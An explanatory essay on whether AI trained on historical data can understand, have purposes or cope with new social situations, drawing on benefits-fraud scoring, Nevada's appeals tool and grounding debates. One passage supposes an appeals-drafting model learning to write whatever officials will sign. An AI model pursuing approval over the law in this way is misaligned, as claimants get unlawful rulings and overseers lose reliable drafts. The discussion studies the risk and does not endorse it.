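# Whether AI trained on historical data can understand, form purposes and handle new social situations

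## What does the argument claim, and what do its terms mean?

Public authorities, banks and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a benefit payment, a loan or a job interview. Most of these systems learn from historical data, that is, from records of what has already happened. A loose group of critics from philosophy, biology, psychology and computer science thinks this is a mistake, and one that better engineering will not fix. They disagree about a good deal, but most of what they say fits into a single argument:

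1. An AI system decides without grounded understanding. (Grounding is a connection between a system's internal symbols or states and the things in the world they are about.)
2. So it has no purposes of its own.
3. It learns from existing records.
4. Records do not reveal causal structure, meaning which things influence which, and so what would change if someone stepped in and altered one of them.
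5. So it fails in unprecedented situations.
6. Social life keeps producing such situations.
7. So it should not govern social life.

Critics tend to emphasise different steps of the argument. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith holds that judgement needs a grounded understanding of the world. The biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues hold that only living things have goals of their own. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study management, argue that prediction from data is no substitute for causal theory. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that algorithms fitted to past data do well only while conditions stay stable. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no mathematical model can capture a system as complex as human society.

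### Two arguments with one conclusion

The steps form two arguments, though they are numbered as one. Steps 1 and 2 make up the argument from understanding, which concerns what kind of thing the system is. Steps 3 to 5 make up the argument from records, which concerns what anyone could learn from the data. Either argument could hold without the other.

Suppose an office has always asked claimants for proof of rent and wants to know what would happen if it stopped. A caseworker with thirty years' experience understands rent, tenants and paperwork. But if she has only old files to go on, she can't learn the answer from them, because the office has never dropped the requirement. The argument from records applies to her in full, even though she understands the subject. If the office ran a trial that dropped the requirement for a random half of new claimants, a program fitted to the trial records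 could forecast the effect on similar claimants without understanding what a tenant is.

The philosopher Christoph Durt (2022) takes a position of this sort in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Integration into the Human Lifeworld*. He holds that AI navigates the world of human meaning, and changes it, in ways that make sense to people, and that it need not be conscious or understand anything to do so. A self-driving car, for example, has to respond correctly to stop signs, regardless of what happens inside it when it "recognises" one. If Durt is right, someone can accept step 1 and still expect AI to perform well.

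The two arguments also need different premises to reach step 7. The argument from records needs step 6 and an unstated assumption that whoever decides instead would cope better. The argument from understanding can do without both, because it can rest on a moral claim that no forecasting score can settle. A person might hold that only a being who grasps what a refused payment means to a family ought to refuse one, however accurate the machine is.

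### How a benefits office scores claimants

A predictor is a model fitted to one body of records that outputs a score or forecast for new cases. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one to screen for fraud in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment, and some of the requests are fraudulent. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official description from December 2025, sets out how the screening works.

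The department first fits a formula to past requests, each of which has some characteristics (X) and an outcome (Y). The fitting procedure adjusts the formula until its output for a given X is close to the share of past requests with that X that went wrong, written P(Y | X). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8 in 100 type A requests and 2 in 100 type B requests turned out to be fraudulent. The formula will then give a new type A request a score of about 8% and a new type B request about 2%. Real models combine many characteristics, but the principle is the same. The procedure does not depend on why type A requests go wrong more often.

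The model scores each new request, and the high-risk ones go to an official, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines them. The official sees no score and doesn't know whether the model selected the case, because the department mixes in a control group of randomly chosen requests. In 2024–25, by DWP's figures, the model was about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection. The department retrains it if performance drops significantly. A graphic in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) also shows the outcomes of reviews going back into the algorithm, so current referrals become part of future records.

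The random referrals illustrate a difference between historical and observational data that matters for step 4. Observational data are records made without anyone deliberately changing the thing whose effect is in question. When DWP chooses at random which requests to review, it is in effect running a small experiment on what a review does, and the resulting files are still historical data. So a system that learns from historical data does not necessarily learn from observational data, which is what the usual worry about causes concerns.

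The word "purpose" can also mean several things. The model's assigned aim is the goal its designers gave it, which is to find fraud. It may also have a learned aim, a goal that its behaviour tracks as a result of training, whether or not anyone intended it. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment of the model's fairness, the department counts a referral as correct when an official then refuses payment. Training on such outcomes rewards a formula for picking out requests that officials refuse, which is close to finding fraud but not identical. If officials were too quick to refuse a certain group of claimants, the formula would tend to copy them. An own purpose would be a goal that matters to the system itself, and nobody supposes that this model minds whether fraud goes down. Step 2 denies only own purposes, and a system without them could still pursue a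 learned aim that its owners never wanted.

A language model is a different kind of system. Developers train it mainly on text, first to predict the next word across an enormous range of documents and then to follow instructions and solve problems. It may also reason step by step, search for information and operate other software. In March 2026 Nevada's employment department was about to start using one for appeals over unemployment benefits, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The tool reviews the documents from an appeal hearing, checks the relevant state law and drafts a ruling, which a human referee must approve. When the tool was still being planned, Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described a general Google model that would look up Nevada law and earlier appeals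 in a database. Nevada did not train a new model on its own files. In tests on old appeals the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed some documents, but the department's director says both faults are now fixed.

The British predictor takes in a fixed list of characteristics and outputs a probability. If Parliament changes the rules, that day's scores still come from a formula fitted under the old ones. The Nevada system can take in a new law the same day, and testing can show whether it applies that law correctly. Step 3 also fits the two systems unequally. It is true of the predictor, but a language model's training text includes textbooks, reports of experiments and people's arguments about causes, and the model can keep gathering information after its training ends.

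### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those in which people use the system. Its two basic kinds are covariate shift and conditional shift. In a covariate shift, the mix of cases, P(X), changes, but the outcomes for each kind of case, P(Y | X), stay the same. In a conditional shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same kind of case now has different outcomes.

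If one request in ten used to be type A, the invented numbers give an overall fraud rate of 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.6%. If a recession then brings in equal numbers of both types, which is a covariate shift, the overall rate nearly doubles to 5%, but every individual score is still right. In a conditional shift, the mix might stay the same while the fraud rate among type B requests rises from 2% to 8%. The formula will still give those requests a score of 2%, and the office will discover the error only as new outcomes come in.

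The terminology varies between papers. Many, including *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026), call a change in P(Y | X) a concept shift. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, uses "conditional shift" for a different change, in the characteristics of cases within each outcome class.

Real episodes tend to mix the two. Universal Credit overpayments reached a record 14.7% of spending in 2021–22 and had fallen to 8.5% by 2025–26, the minister Andrew Western (2026) told Parliament. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's budget watchdog, examined the pandemic surge in fraud and error across the welfare system. Its *Welfare trends report* (2026) attributes the surge mainly to people who made new claims during the pandemic, and so probably to the temporary loosening of procedures. The OBR also pointed to a greater willingness to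 commit fraud, according to The Straits Times' *Welfare fraud costs Britain $17 billion as Burnham vows crackdown*.

A wave of new claimants sounds like a covariate shift, while looser procedures and more willingness to cheat sound like a conditional shift. The right label depends partly on what the office records. If its files show which claims went through the looser procedure, those claims are a new kind of case. If they don't, the new claims look like old ones but turn out differently, which is a conditional shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says conditional shifts are so common in tables of records because important variables are missing from them.

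### Two senses of "unprecedented"

A situation is unprecedented if its combination of conditions or its underlying rules are absent from the training data. Step 5 could be true of only one of these two kinds.

Suppose the office has dealt with many couples and many self-employed people, but never with a self-employed couple. Chen and Xia prove that when new cases like this fall outside the range of the training data, the data leave P(Y | X) undetermined, so any value is compatible with the records. The predictor still outputs a score, which depends on the assumptions in its formula, for instance that the effects of being in a couple and being self-employed simply add up. If they do add up, the score may be quite good. To measure shift despite this problem, Chen and Xia compare new cases mostly with nearby old ones, which requires someone to define "nearby".

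A change in the rules is a different problem from a new combination of familiar elements. DWP once required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. Dropping such a requirement presumably changes which false claims would succeed. Each element of the requests may look the same as before, even though the relationship between X and Y has changed. The ability to handle new combinations doesn't help with this. The system needs either information about the new rule and a way to work out its consequences, or enough new outcomes to refit the formula.

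### Birhane's version of the argument

In her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane (2021) applied the whole argument to society. She holds that AI systems neither understand nor intend, because both "require sense-making and precarious embodied existence". She bases steps 1 and 2 on the same premise, that machines are not living bodies with something at stake, so she doesn't quite derive step 2 from step 1. She discusses causes only briefly, saying that machine learning reveals statistical correlations "with no understanding of causal mechanisms".

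The argument rests mainly on the complexity of people and societies. Birhane treats both as complex adaptive systems, made up of many parts that interact and keep adjusting to one another. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, list the features of such systems: feedback loops, long delays between an action and its effect, small changes with large consequences, and patterns that no one could predict from the parts alone. Birhane takes from the complexity theorist Paul Cilliers the claim that any simplified model of such a system leaves something out, so a perfect model would have to be as complex as the system itself. She concludes that people are unpredictable in principle, and that more data and computing power would not change this. She adds that models built on past records repeat the patterns in those records. Her example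 is a hiring tool that Amazon trained on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and abandoned in 2018 after discovering that it discriminated against women.

Her conclusion is more qualified than the numbered argument. She says she does not oppose all prediction or all classification, and she allows that one may be able to forecast a person's "general dynamics" within a certain context and time, but she rules out precise prediction of specific behaviour. That leaves a gap before step 5, since no useful model is perfect, and a benefits office may need only to do better than picking files at random. She also has a second argument for step 7, which doesn't depend on failure. Where the records reflect an unjust society, she argues, an "accurate" prediction may only measure how closely someone fits a stereotype, and the people harmed are those who were already worse off.

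Martin and colleagues start from the same picture of society but reach a different conclusion. They want developers to involve affected communities in designing AI systems and to work out with them what causes the problem at hand. So step 7 does not follow from step 6 alone. Birhane finished the thesis in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and wrote mainly about systems that sort, classify and score people. How much of the thesis applies to language models is an open question.

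### What would count as evidence

Whether test results bear on step 1 depends on what understanding requires. If understanding shows in performance, a system that still answers correctly when someone changes the wording or adds irrelevant detail is evidence against the step, and a system that starts giving wrong answers is evidence for it. If understanding requires a living body, as Birhane thinks, no test score is relevant, and the dispute is about why a body should be necessary. Step 2 has the same difficulty. Experiments can show that a system pursues a goal nobody assigned to it, which establishes a learned aim. Showing that this aim is the system's own purpose also requires a theory of what makes a goal matter to the thing that has it.

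Step 3 depends on how developers build a given system, and a system that learns from the results of its own actions would be at least a partial exception. Step 4 is largely mathematical. A proof that two different causal structures would generate exactly the same records supports it. Cases of identification, where someone shows that a causal quantity can be calculated from the available data plus stated assumptions, count against it. The question is then whether those assumptions are true.

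Step 5 is the easiest to test. Researchers can fit a system under one set of conditions and score it under another, testing each kind of shift separately. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) did this for TabPFN v2, a general-purpose model for tabular data, and for XGBoost, a widely used method of fitting predictors. Both were more accurate on the datasets with covariate shift than on those with conditional shift. These tests apply to predictors, and a language model that can read about the change needs different ones. Both kinds of test need a more precise definition of "fails" than "does worse than before".

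A series of social forecasts that failed because the conditions or rules were new, rather than because the forecasts had always been imprecise, would support step 6. Long periods in which old patterns held would count against it. In step 7, "govern" can mean anything from choosing which files an official opens to issuing rulings with no official involved. In both the British and the Nevada systems, a person makes the final decision. The most direct test of step 7 is to compare what happens to claimants when a system decides and when officials decide the same cases without one. Even a clear result would not answer the objection that a machine should not make such decisions.

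## Does deciding well require grounded understanding?

Step 1 is the claim that AI systems decide without grounded understanding. A critic who uses it to warn about benefit decisions has to show that the missing understanding makes those decisions worse. Whether it does depends on what "understanding" means. It can mean experience, such as knowing what it is like to be behind on the rent, which an official may have and a program presumably lacks. It can mean reference, which a thought or word has when it is about something in the world. Or it can mean a usable model of a domain, which lets someone work out what would follow if the facts of a case were different. The best-known arguments against machine understanding are mostly about reference, and it is not obvious that good decisions depend on reference.

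### The Chinese room

By 1980, computer scientists had written programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger arrived burnt, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that these programs understood nothing.

John Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him a story and some questions in Chinese, along with English rules for matching Chinese characters to other characters purely by their shapes. He follows the rules to produce replies, which in time become "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers", though he has no idea what they mean. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program. So if running the program doesn't make him understand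 Chinese, it doesn't make the computer understand Chinese either.

One reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and still not understand a word of Chinese. To those who might insist that a second system inside him now understands it, he objects that their only evidence is the quality of the answers, and whether good answers prove understanding is the point in dispute. That objection is fair, but his own argument relies on the intuition that he would know if anything in him understood Chinese, which his opponents need not share.

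Whoever is right in that exchange, the Chinese room argument assumes that the machine's answers are perfect. If the room handled benefit applications in Chinese, claimants would get the same replies a Chinese-speaking official would give. So the argument might establish step 1, but it gives no reason to expect bad decisions.

### The dictionary and the octopus

*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) treats the Chinese room as a challenge to explain how a whole system can understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned this into a question about the symbols themselves, which he called the symbol grounding problem. As Coelho Mollo and Millière recount in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), he asked how a system that knew no language could learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.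 Each string of characters it looked up would lead only to other strings, so something has to connect at least some of the symbols to the things they stand for.

Harnad thought the problem was solvable, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his proposal. A system first forms sensory copies of the objects in front of it. It then reduces these to the features that distinguish one category from another, and attaches names to the categories. After that, it can combine names to build further meanings. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from being told that it looks like a horse with stripes.

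In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller apply the problem to language models. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. On their account, understanding an utterance means recovering the speaker's intention from the words. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

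Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well. Then the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, so it falls back on "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer. GPT-2, a language model of the time, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

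This argument, unlike Searle's, predicts observable failures, which a critic needs to get from step 1 to bad decisions. But the prediction has not held up well. By 2023, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. A defender can say that current systems also learn from images and human ratings, so they are no longer trained on form alone. That may save the principle, but it would then not apply to the systems a public authority would buy.

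The octopus also had little information. It had overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes what engineers, sailors and cooks have written about ropes and coconuts. Perhaps the octopus fails only because the two people never explained ropes in their telegraph messages.

### Can text connect a system to the world?

A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and does its calculations on those. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask Harnad's question about the vectors: can they be about anything outside language, whether or not a human interprets them? They call this the vector grounding problem, and they find five different things that people have meant by "grounding":

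- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, as the word "Paris" picks out a city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to stored sights, sounds and movements, such as those of kicking a football.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, as "bachelor" goes with "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they check that they mean the same thing.
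- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of facts, such as a medical database.

They think only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four connect representations to more representations. An inner image of a football is still something inside the system, and one can still ask what makes it an image of a football. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. A network then learns from millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. It would have far richer data than a language model, but it would still be learning from other people's contact with the world.

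A match between the relations among words and the relations among things is not enough to fix what the words refer to, because such matches are too easy to find. When researchers gave the language model GPT-3 some colour words with their numerical red-green-blue codes, it did well at producing codes for colour words it had not been shown. The relations among its colour words seem to mirror the relations among colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this match as suggestive.

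They add two conditions from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what an inner state means by what evolution or learning selected it to do. First, the state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution or learning must have kept the state because it carried that information. The second condition makes error possible. The function of certain brain cells is to detect edges, so when one fires and there is no edge, its signal is wrong.

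On this view, language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the training text were in touch with the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others. The two philosophers think models can meet the second condition mainly through the training that follows next-word prediction, in which people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness. This training keeps the internal states that help produce true answers, so a false answer fails by the standard that shaped the model. The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) still concludes that models can achieve reference without a body or images.

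Coelho Mollo and Millière may put too much weight on ratings. Martin Schüle's *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that training on ratings adjusts a model's outputs but does little to its internal representations, since earlier models showed similar abilities with words without it. If so, much of a model's competence comes from predicting text, the stage of training where the case for reference is weakest. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that prediction alone may sometimes be enough, for instance when a model learns to predict legal moves in a board game. They also say that an internal state can have content in a system that has no mind and understands nothing. So even if their argument succeeds, it defeats step 1 only where "understanding" means reference.

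### Borrowed grounding

Florin Cojocariu, a philosophy student in Bucharest, accepts in his reply *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026) that training is a kind of selection but asks what it selects for. A frog whose fly-detecting cells misfire goes hungry, so its survival depends on tracking flies. A language model's training instead rewards text that people approve of. He argues that the model's connection to the world comes from these raters, who know the world, and compares the model to a map drawn from other maps.

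He then imagines settlers taking an Earth-trained model to Mars. Gravity there is 0.38 of Earth's, so "heavy" and "light" slowly change meaning for them, and "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum. The settlers' language adapts because their lives have changed. He says the model will keep suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until its makers retrain it on the settlers' own writing.

Any model whose users have told it where they are seems unlikely to make this mistake, because people on Earth have written a great deal about the Martian atmosphere. The example works better against a predictor like the British one, whose formula stays fixed until someone refits it. A settler who had only Earth records would make similar mistakes. The model in the story lacks news from Mars, which is the problem raised in the argument from records. Some of that problem remains for a language model,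 since it has to wait for a person or instrument to report what nobody has yet written down.

Cojocariu also concludes that no test conducted in language could distinguish a grounded speaker from a system with a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. This hardly helps the critics of AI decisions, since many official decisions consist of reading documents and writing a ruling. If he is right, a system could be entirely ungrounded and no one could tell from its rulings.

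In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee (2026) takes a position in between. He thinks any reference in a language model is derivative, inherited from human practice through text and stored in numerical form. But he points out that nobody can inspect the link between another person's words and the world either. People judge that a speaker is referring to Paris because she tells it apart from other places, accepts corrections and carries on the conversation sensibly. An authority can check for all of these in a machine, although Rhee would not call passing those checks human understanding.

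### Acting without understanding

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, accepts step 1 outright. He describes AI as agency without intelligence, meaning it can act successfully in the world without understanding. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue that language models bypass the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using content that humans have already grounded.

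They also define success precisely. Take a person in some situation h, with certain background knowledge and a question. P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. P_AI(h) is the set of claims a reader would draw from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, if it contains nothing that the reliable sources would not support. Anything outside that set is a hallucination. Soundness is therefore not the same as truth. If the official guidance is wrong, a sound answer can repeat the error, and a lucky guess that turns out to be true still counts as a hallucination.

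Ambiguity makes the standard stricter. Suppose two claimants type, "My partner has left. Does my payment change?" One partner has moved out for good, and the other has gone away to work for three weeks. The system can safely say only what is true in both situations. In practice, it should probably ask which situation applies.

Floridi and colleagues think hallucinations are built into the technology, but that better data, tools and checking can widen the range of situations in which its answers are sound. Reliability then has to be measured case by case. In their diagram, only the human has a direct route from their situation to the world. An official, for example, can go and look at the flat. When conditions are so new that nobody has written anything reliable about them, a system without that route can give sound answers only by saying very little.

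The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two colleagues see language models as a way for people to use information that other people have gathered, not as agents. Their paper *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) classes the models with writing, markets and bureaucracies. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter, for example, is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Farrell and Shalizi's later essay *AI as Social Technology* again calls it a category error to see these models as self-motivated agents in the making.

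On this view, saying that a model lacks understanding is hardly a criticism. A market price summarises countless facts about production, and buyers can act on it without knowing any of them. But such summaries leave things out, sometimes with disastrous results. Farrell and colleagues point out that before the 2008 crash, central banks relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. They expect language models to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones, and later forecasting tests provide evidence on this prediction. But they base it on the models reproducing the patterns of their training data, which is the argument from records again.

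Farrell and colleagues ask when the flaws of large models are better or worse than those of systems built around human workers. A benefits office, for example, already reduces a household to boxes on a form. A critic who compares the machine with an official who understands each household perfectly does not address that question.

### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith argues most directly that a lack of understanding will damage decisions. In *What’s Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American, he calls what computers do "reckoning", by which he means manipulating representations that someone or something has presented to them. He describes judgement as a seasoned ability to deliberate with an open mind, which requires a system to be accountable to the world itself.

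His example is a cup of coffee that seems to leap two inches into the air. He would not believe his eyes. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk, or that there had been an earthquake. Because he takes the world to be one connected whole in which cups do not leap, he treats the appearance as a mistake and looks for its source. If necessary he would revise the categories he was using. Smith holds that no finite model of the world can replace this ability, since not everything important can be said in advance. A child left in charge who lets a catastrophe happen can truthfully protest that he did everything he was told. Only a system that has something at stake, and cares about what it is thinking about, will keep checking its ideas against reality. (Caring may also matter as a source of purposes, which is a separate issue.)

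This argument combines two claims. The first is that good decisions sometimes require noticing that the categories are wrong, as when a form offers "single" or "couple" and a claimant's household is neither. That is plausible, and an authority can test a system for this ability by giving it cases that don't fit the form. The second claim, that only a being that cares can do this, has weaker support. A program can treat an impossible reading as a sign of a faulty sensor without caring about anything, and officials with a lot at stake sometimes approve bad files. Smith could answer that programmed checks cover only the errors someone foresaw, whereas a person who cares keeps looking. The dispute is therefore over whether training can make a system with nothing at stake check for errors nobody foresaw, and the definition of judgement cannot settle that.

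### What a decision needs

Experience seems to help people decide mainly by giving them information. People born blind learn what animals look like from language, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that their knowledge agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions but diverges on colour. Similarly, an official who has never rented can decide a rent case, though she may miss something a tenant would think to ask about. Tests could look for similar gaps in a machine.

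Reference is even less closely tied to performance. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, it depends on a system's history. If one system were produced by training and another with identical weights were assembled by a freak accident, both would give the same answers to the same questions, but on this account only the trained one would refer to anything. Any theory that makes reference depend on history in this way allows a system to lack it and still make all the same decisions.

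A system that lacks understanding in the sense of a usable model does make bad decisions, at least in cases that depart from the usual pattern. Suppose the rules cover rent on a home that a claimant intends to return to, and a woman writes that since a flood she has been sleeping at her sister's while still paying for her flat. To decide well, a system has to work out which address the rule applies to, and what would change if the landlord ended the lease or the sister began to charge her. A system that only reacted to the word "rent" would get some of these variations wrong. Neither the Chinese room nor the dictionary shows that machines lack usable models. Experiments are needed to find that out, including those that look for models of the world inside trained agents.

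Some narrow tasks don't require even a usable model. DWP's fraud formula cannot predict how a flood would change a claimant's living arrangements, but it identifies risky requests much better than random selection does, as long as past patterns hold.

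## Can an AI system have purposes of its own?

Step 2 of the argument is that AI systems have no purposes of their own because they lack grounded understanding. Suppose an office uses a language model to draft rulings on benefit appeals. Its assigned aim is to draft rulings that follow the law. If its training rewarded drafts that officials approved, it may have the learned aim of writing whatever officials will sign. The model would have a purpose of its own only if the rulings, or its own fate, mattered to it.

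Theories of purpose disagree about what it takes for a goal to matter to the thing that pursues it.

### Purpose as feedback

The least demanding theory of purpose came out of wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. They then wrote a short essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which considers only what a thing does and ignores how it is built. They call behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed at some final condition, and they suggest that all such behaviour needs negative feedback, in which the thing uses signals from the goal to detect how far off it is and acts to reduce the error.

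A clock has no purpose in this sense. Its maker had one, but the clock does not move towards any final condition. A gun has none either, since it fires the same way whether or not anyone is aiming. A torpedo that homes in on its target is "intrinsically purposeful", because it keeps correcting its own course.

The same analysis applies to animals. A homing machine that corrects too strongly swings further and further to either side and misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, have a similar problem when they lift a glass of water. Their hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where it predicts the mouse will be, but some machines predict in this way too.

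On this theory, the fraud model that screens requests for benefit advances has no purpose while it scores a request, because it gets no feedback about how far off its score is. The larger system has a purpose, because the department checks the model's performance and retrains it when performance drops. A language model also has a purpose when it runs a piece of code, reads the error message and tries again. If purpose requires only feedback, then step 2 is false, and it was already false for torpedoes.

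Most critics would say that the theory explains how a thing uses feedback to pursue a goal but not whose goal it is, which is what they care about. A thermostat corrects its errors, but a cold room is bad for the people in it and not for the thermostat.

### Purposes that come from being alive

Immanuel Kant proposed a different criterion in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). He called a thing a natural purpose if it is in some sense both cause and effect of itself. A tree makes its own leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. In a watch, one wheel moves another but doesn't produce it, and a broken watch doesn't repair itself. Kant thought people have to judge organisms as if they were purposive in order to study them, but he did not claim to have found purposes in nature itself.

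Some biologists and philosophers now make the stronger claim that organisms really do have goals. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that these goals come from the way living things maintain themselves. A cell's enzymes drive the reactions that build its parts, including more enzymes. Each process depends on others in the same cell, and the cell falls apart if it stops drawing energy from outside. So the cell has one basic goal, to keep producing itself, and some things are good or bad for it by that standard. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison is pursuing this goal without intention or awareness.

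On this view, nothing that happens to an algorithm can be good or bad for it, so the "rewards" that developers use in training are rewards only metaphorically. Someone else also starts the algorithm and sets its target.

### The problem of relevance

Jaeger and colleagues use this account of goals to argue that machines cannot make sense of the world as organisms do. They distinguish between small and large worlds, an idea they credit to the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, someone has defined the possible situations and actions in advance, as in chess. In a large world nobody has, and the clues are scarce, ambiguous or misleading. In their view, organisms live in a large world, but an algorithm always works in a small one because it can only perform defined operations on defined symbols.

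Before an organism can solve any problem in a large world, it has to work out which of the world's countless features matter to what it is doing. This is called the problem of relevance. A caseworker who reads a letter about a flooded flat notices the date of the flood and ignores the colour of the ink. If she suspected a forgery, she might look at the ink first.

Rules of thumb don't solve the problem of relevance. Each rule works only for certain kinds of case, and the caseworker already has to know which features matter to recognise those kinds. A programmer can't simply have the machine search for the relevant features either, because nobody can list all the candidates in advance and the relevant ones have no property in common across situations. The programmer would also have to decide where the machine should search, which is another problem of relevance that would need its own search,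 and so on without end.

They conclude that no set of explicit rules can completely capture how organisms find what is relevant, and that organisms, which manage it anyway, cannot be doing it by running an algorithm. Organisms have goals instead. For example, an open door is an opportunity for someone who wants to leave the room. When an organism acts on such an opportunity, new ones appear and its goals may shift, so it keeps trying out competing strategies and adjusting them. In bacteria, most of the trying out has happened through natural selection over many generations.

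Jaeger and colleagues reverse step 2 of the numbered argument, which infers a lack of purposes from a lack of understanding. They start from the lack of purposes and conclude that the system lacks understanding, because nothing can be relevant to a system for which nothing is good or bad. If they are right, a system's skill with language is weak evidence that it has purposes.

### What the argument assumes about formalisation

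The argument is weakest where it moves from "no complete formal theory of relevance is possible" to "no algorithm can find what is relevant". Organisms don't need a complete theory because, on the paper's own account, they only have to choose well enough, and they often get it wrong, as when a bacterium follows sugar into danger. An algorithm that chose well enough, with some failures, wouldn't need a complete theory either. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic the process. They insist only that the imitation will never be complete, but a good imitation might be enough for a benefits office.

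They support the claim by analogy with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic and can be listed by a mechanical procedure, some true statements can't be proved from it. They argue that if mathematics can't be completely formalised, we shouldn't be surprised that the world can't be either. But Gödel's result does not show that people can prove everything a machine can't, so the analogy gives little reason to think that organisms are free of the limits that apply to machines.

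The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that no computation could fully capture a living system, because its parts produce one another in a circle. Other researchers later simulated his model in a standard mathematical language for computation. In a footnote, Jaeger and colleagues make a significant concession by replying that "computability is not the issue, but formalizability is". They say a simulation only calculates how the parts would build one another, whereas an organism's parts physically do so. That is a good reason to deny that a simulated cell is alive, but it is less clear why a system would have to build itself to notice that the date of a flood matters.

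The premise about small worlds also fits some systems better than others. It fits the fraud model well, because that model takes in a fixed list of characteristics and a flood isn't on the list. It fits a language model less well. The developers also fix a language model's symbols in advance, but those symbols are pieces of text, and people can use them to describe a flood, a forgery or a kind of household that no developer thought of.

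Jaeger and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that if a programmer gives an algorithm several ways of framing a problem, and rules for choosing between them, the result is just one larger frame. One could say much the same of a bacterium, though, since evolution settled most of its responses before it existed. They would presumably reply that the bacterium's ancestors arrived at those responses by staying alive, while someone outside the algorithm chose its target. That may be a real difference in where the goals come from, but it does not show that a system with goals chosen by someone else must be bad at finding what is relevant to them.

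### Norms and ends from outside

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply a similar theory directly to language models. They take agency to require three things:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Normativity: what it needs in order to keep going sets standards by which it can succeed or fail.
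- Interactional asymmetry: the system itself is the source of what it does, guided by those standards.

The third condition separates a system's own actions from events that merely serve its goals. When a nurse looks after a patient, the care serves the patient's goals, but the nurse is the one acting.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail the first two conditions. People build and maintain them, and the hardware runs the same way whatever it is computing. The models' goals come from a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and a model is in no danger if it does badly. As further evidence, they say models often fail to notice a mistake until someone asks about it. They are less strict on the third condition. A model that waits for a prompt is passive, but one that writes a plan and then works from it has some control over what it does next.

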